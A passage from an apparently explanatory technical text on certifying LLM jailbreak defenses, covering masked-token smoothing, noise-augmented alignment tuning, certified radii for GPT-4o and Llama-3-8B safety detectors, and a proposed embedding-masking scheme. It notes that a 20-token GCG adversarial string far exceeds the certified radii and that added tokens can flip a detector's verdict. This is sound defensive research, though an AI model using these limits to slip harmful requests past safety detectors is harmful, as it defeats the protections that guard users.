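An ordinary chat model may not recognise a harmful request when most of the words are missing. Cheng and colleagues therefore fine-tune the model first, which they call noise-augmented alignment tuning. This is like training a model on the embedding noise used at inference, but with masking instead of noise. They take prompts labelled as safe or harmful, hide a random share of the tokens, and adjust the weights to make the correct label or a refusal more likely. The share varies during training so that the model learns to handle different amounts of missing text. The training is meant to raise p, because p limits how many changes the bound can cover.

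Hiding tokens still lowers accuracy after training. The trained model's MMLU score was 68.3% with 90% of the tokens kept, 62.4% with 40% and 34.2% with 10%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. An operator has to keep less than half the tokens to certify even one substitution under the correct bound, so the settings that provide a guarantee also make ordinary answers worse. Using the masked copies only as a gate and answering from the full prompt would avoid most of that loss, as with the Gaussian gate described earlier.

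### Certificates for safety detectors

Chen and colleagues certify a safety detector (a model that labels a prompt as safe or harmful) under two kinds of noise, one that hides randomly chosen tokens and one that replaces them with random tokens from the vocabulary. Their proof uses the same worst-case argument as the Gaussian proof, but applies it to noisy texts instead of points in space. If the detector gives only yes-or-no answers, each noisy text must be wholly caught or wholly missed, which can slightly improve the bound.

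With random replacement, they certified a GPT-4o detector against an average of 2.02 changed tokens anywhere in the prompt. A Llama-3-8B detector reached an average of 6.41 tokens when the attacker could change only a padded region set aside for the attack string. These radii are far smaller than those Cheng and colleagues report, and the first is close to the two tokens in the worked example above. A 20-token GCG string far exceeds both.

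A radius can also be too large. Chen and colleagues point out that 20 added tokens can turn a harmful request into a harmless one, for instance by asking the model to refuse and explain the danger. A detector that gave the same verdict for every possible 20-token addition would therefore sometimes be wrong.

The masking proof suggests how embedding noise could get a comparable guarantee. An operator could replace a random selection of the user's embeddings with one fixed vector, and could also add Gaussian noise to the rest. A replaced embedding keeps no trace of the original token, so the bound p > 3/2 − ρ applies unchanged. The bound depends only on how many positions are altered, regardless of how far each vector moves, so it would also cover an attacker who submits embeddings directly, provided they alter only one or two. Gaussian noise alone can't give this guarantee at usable strengths.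 The operator would still need a model that refuses when most of a request is missing, and nobody seems to have tried this with a chat model's embeddings.
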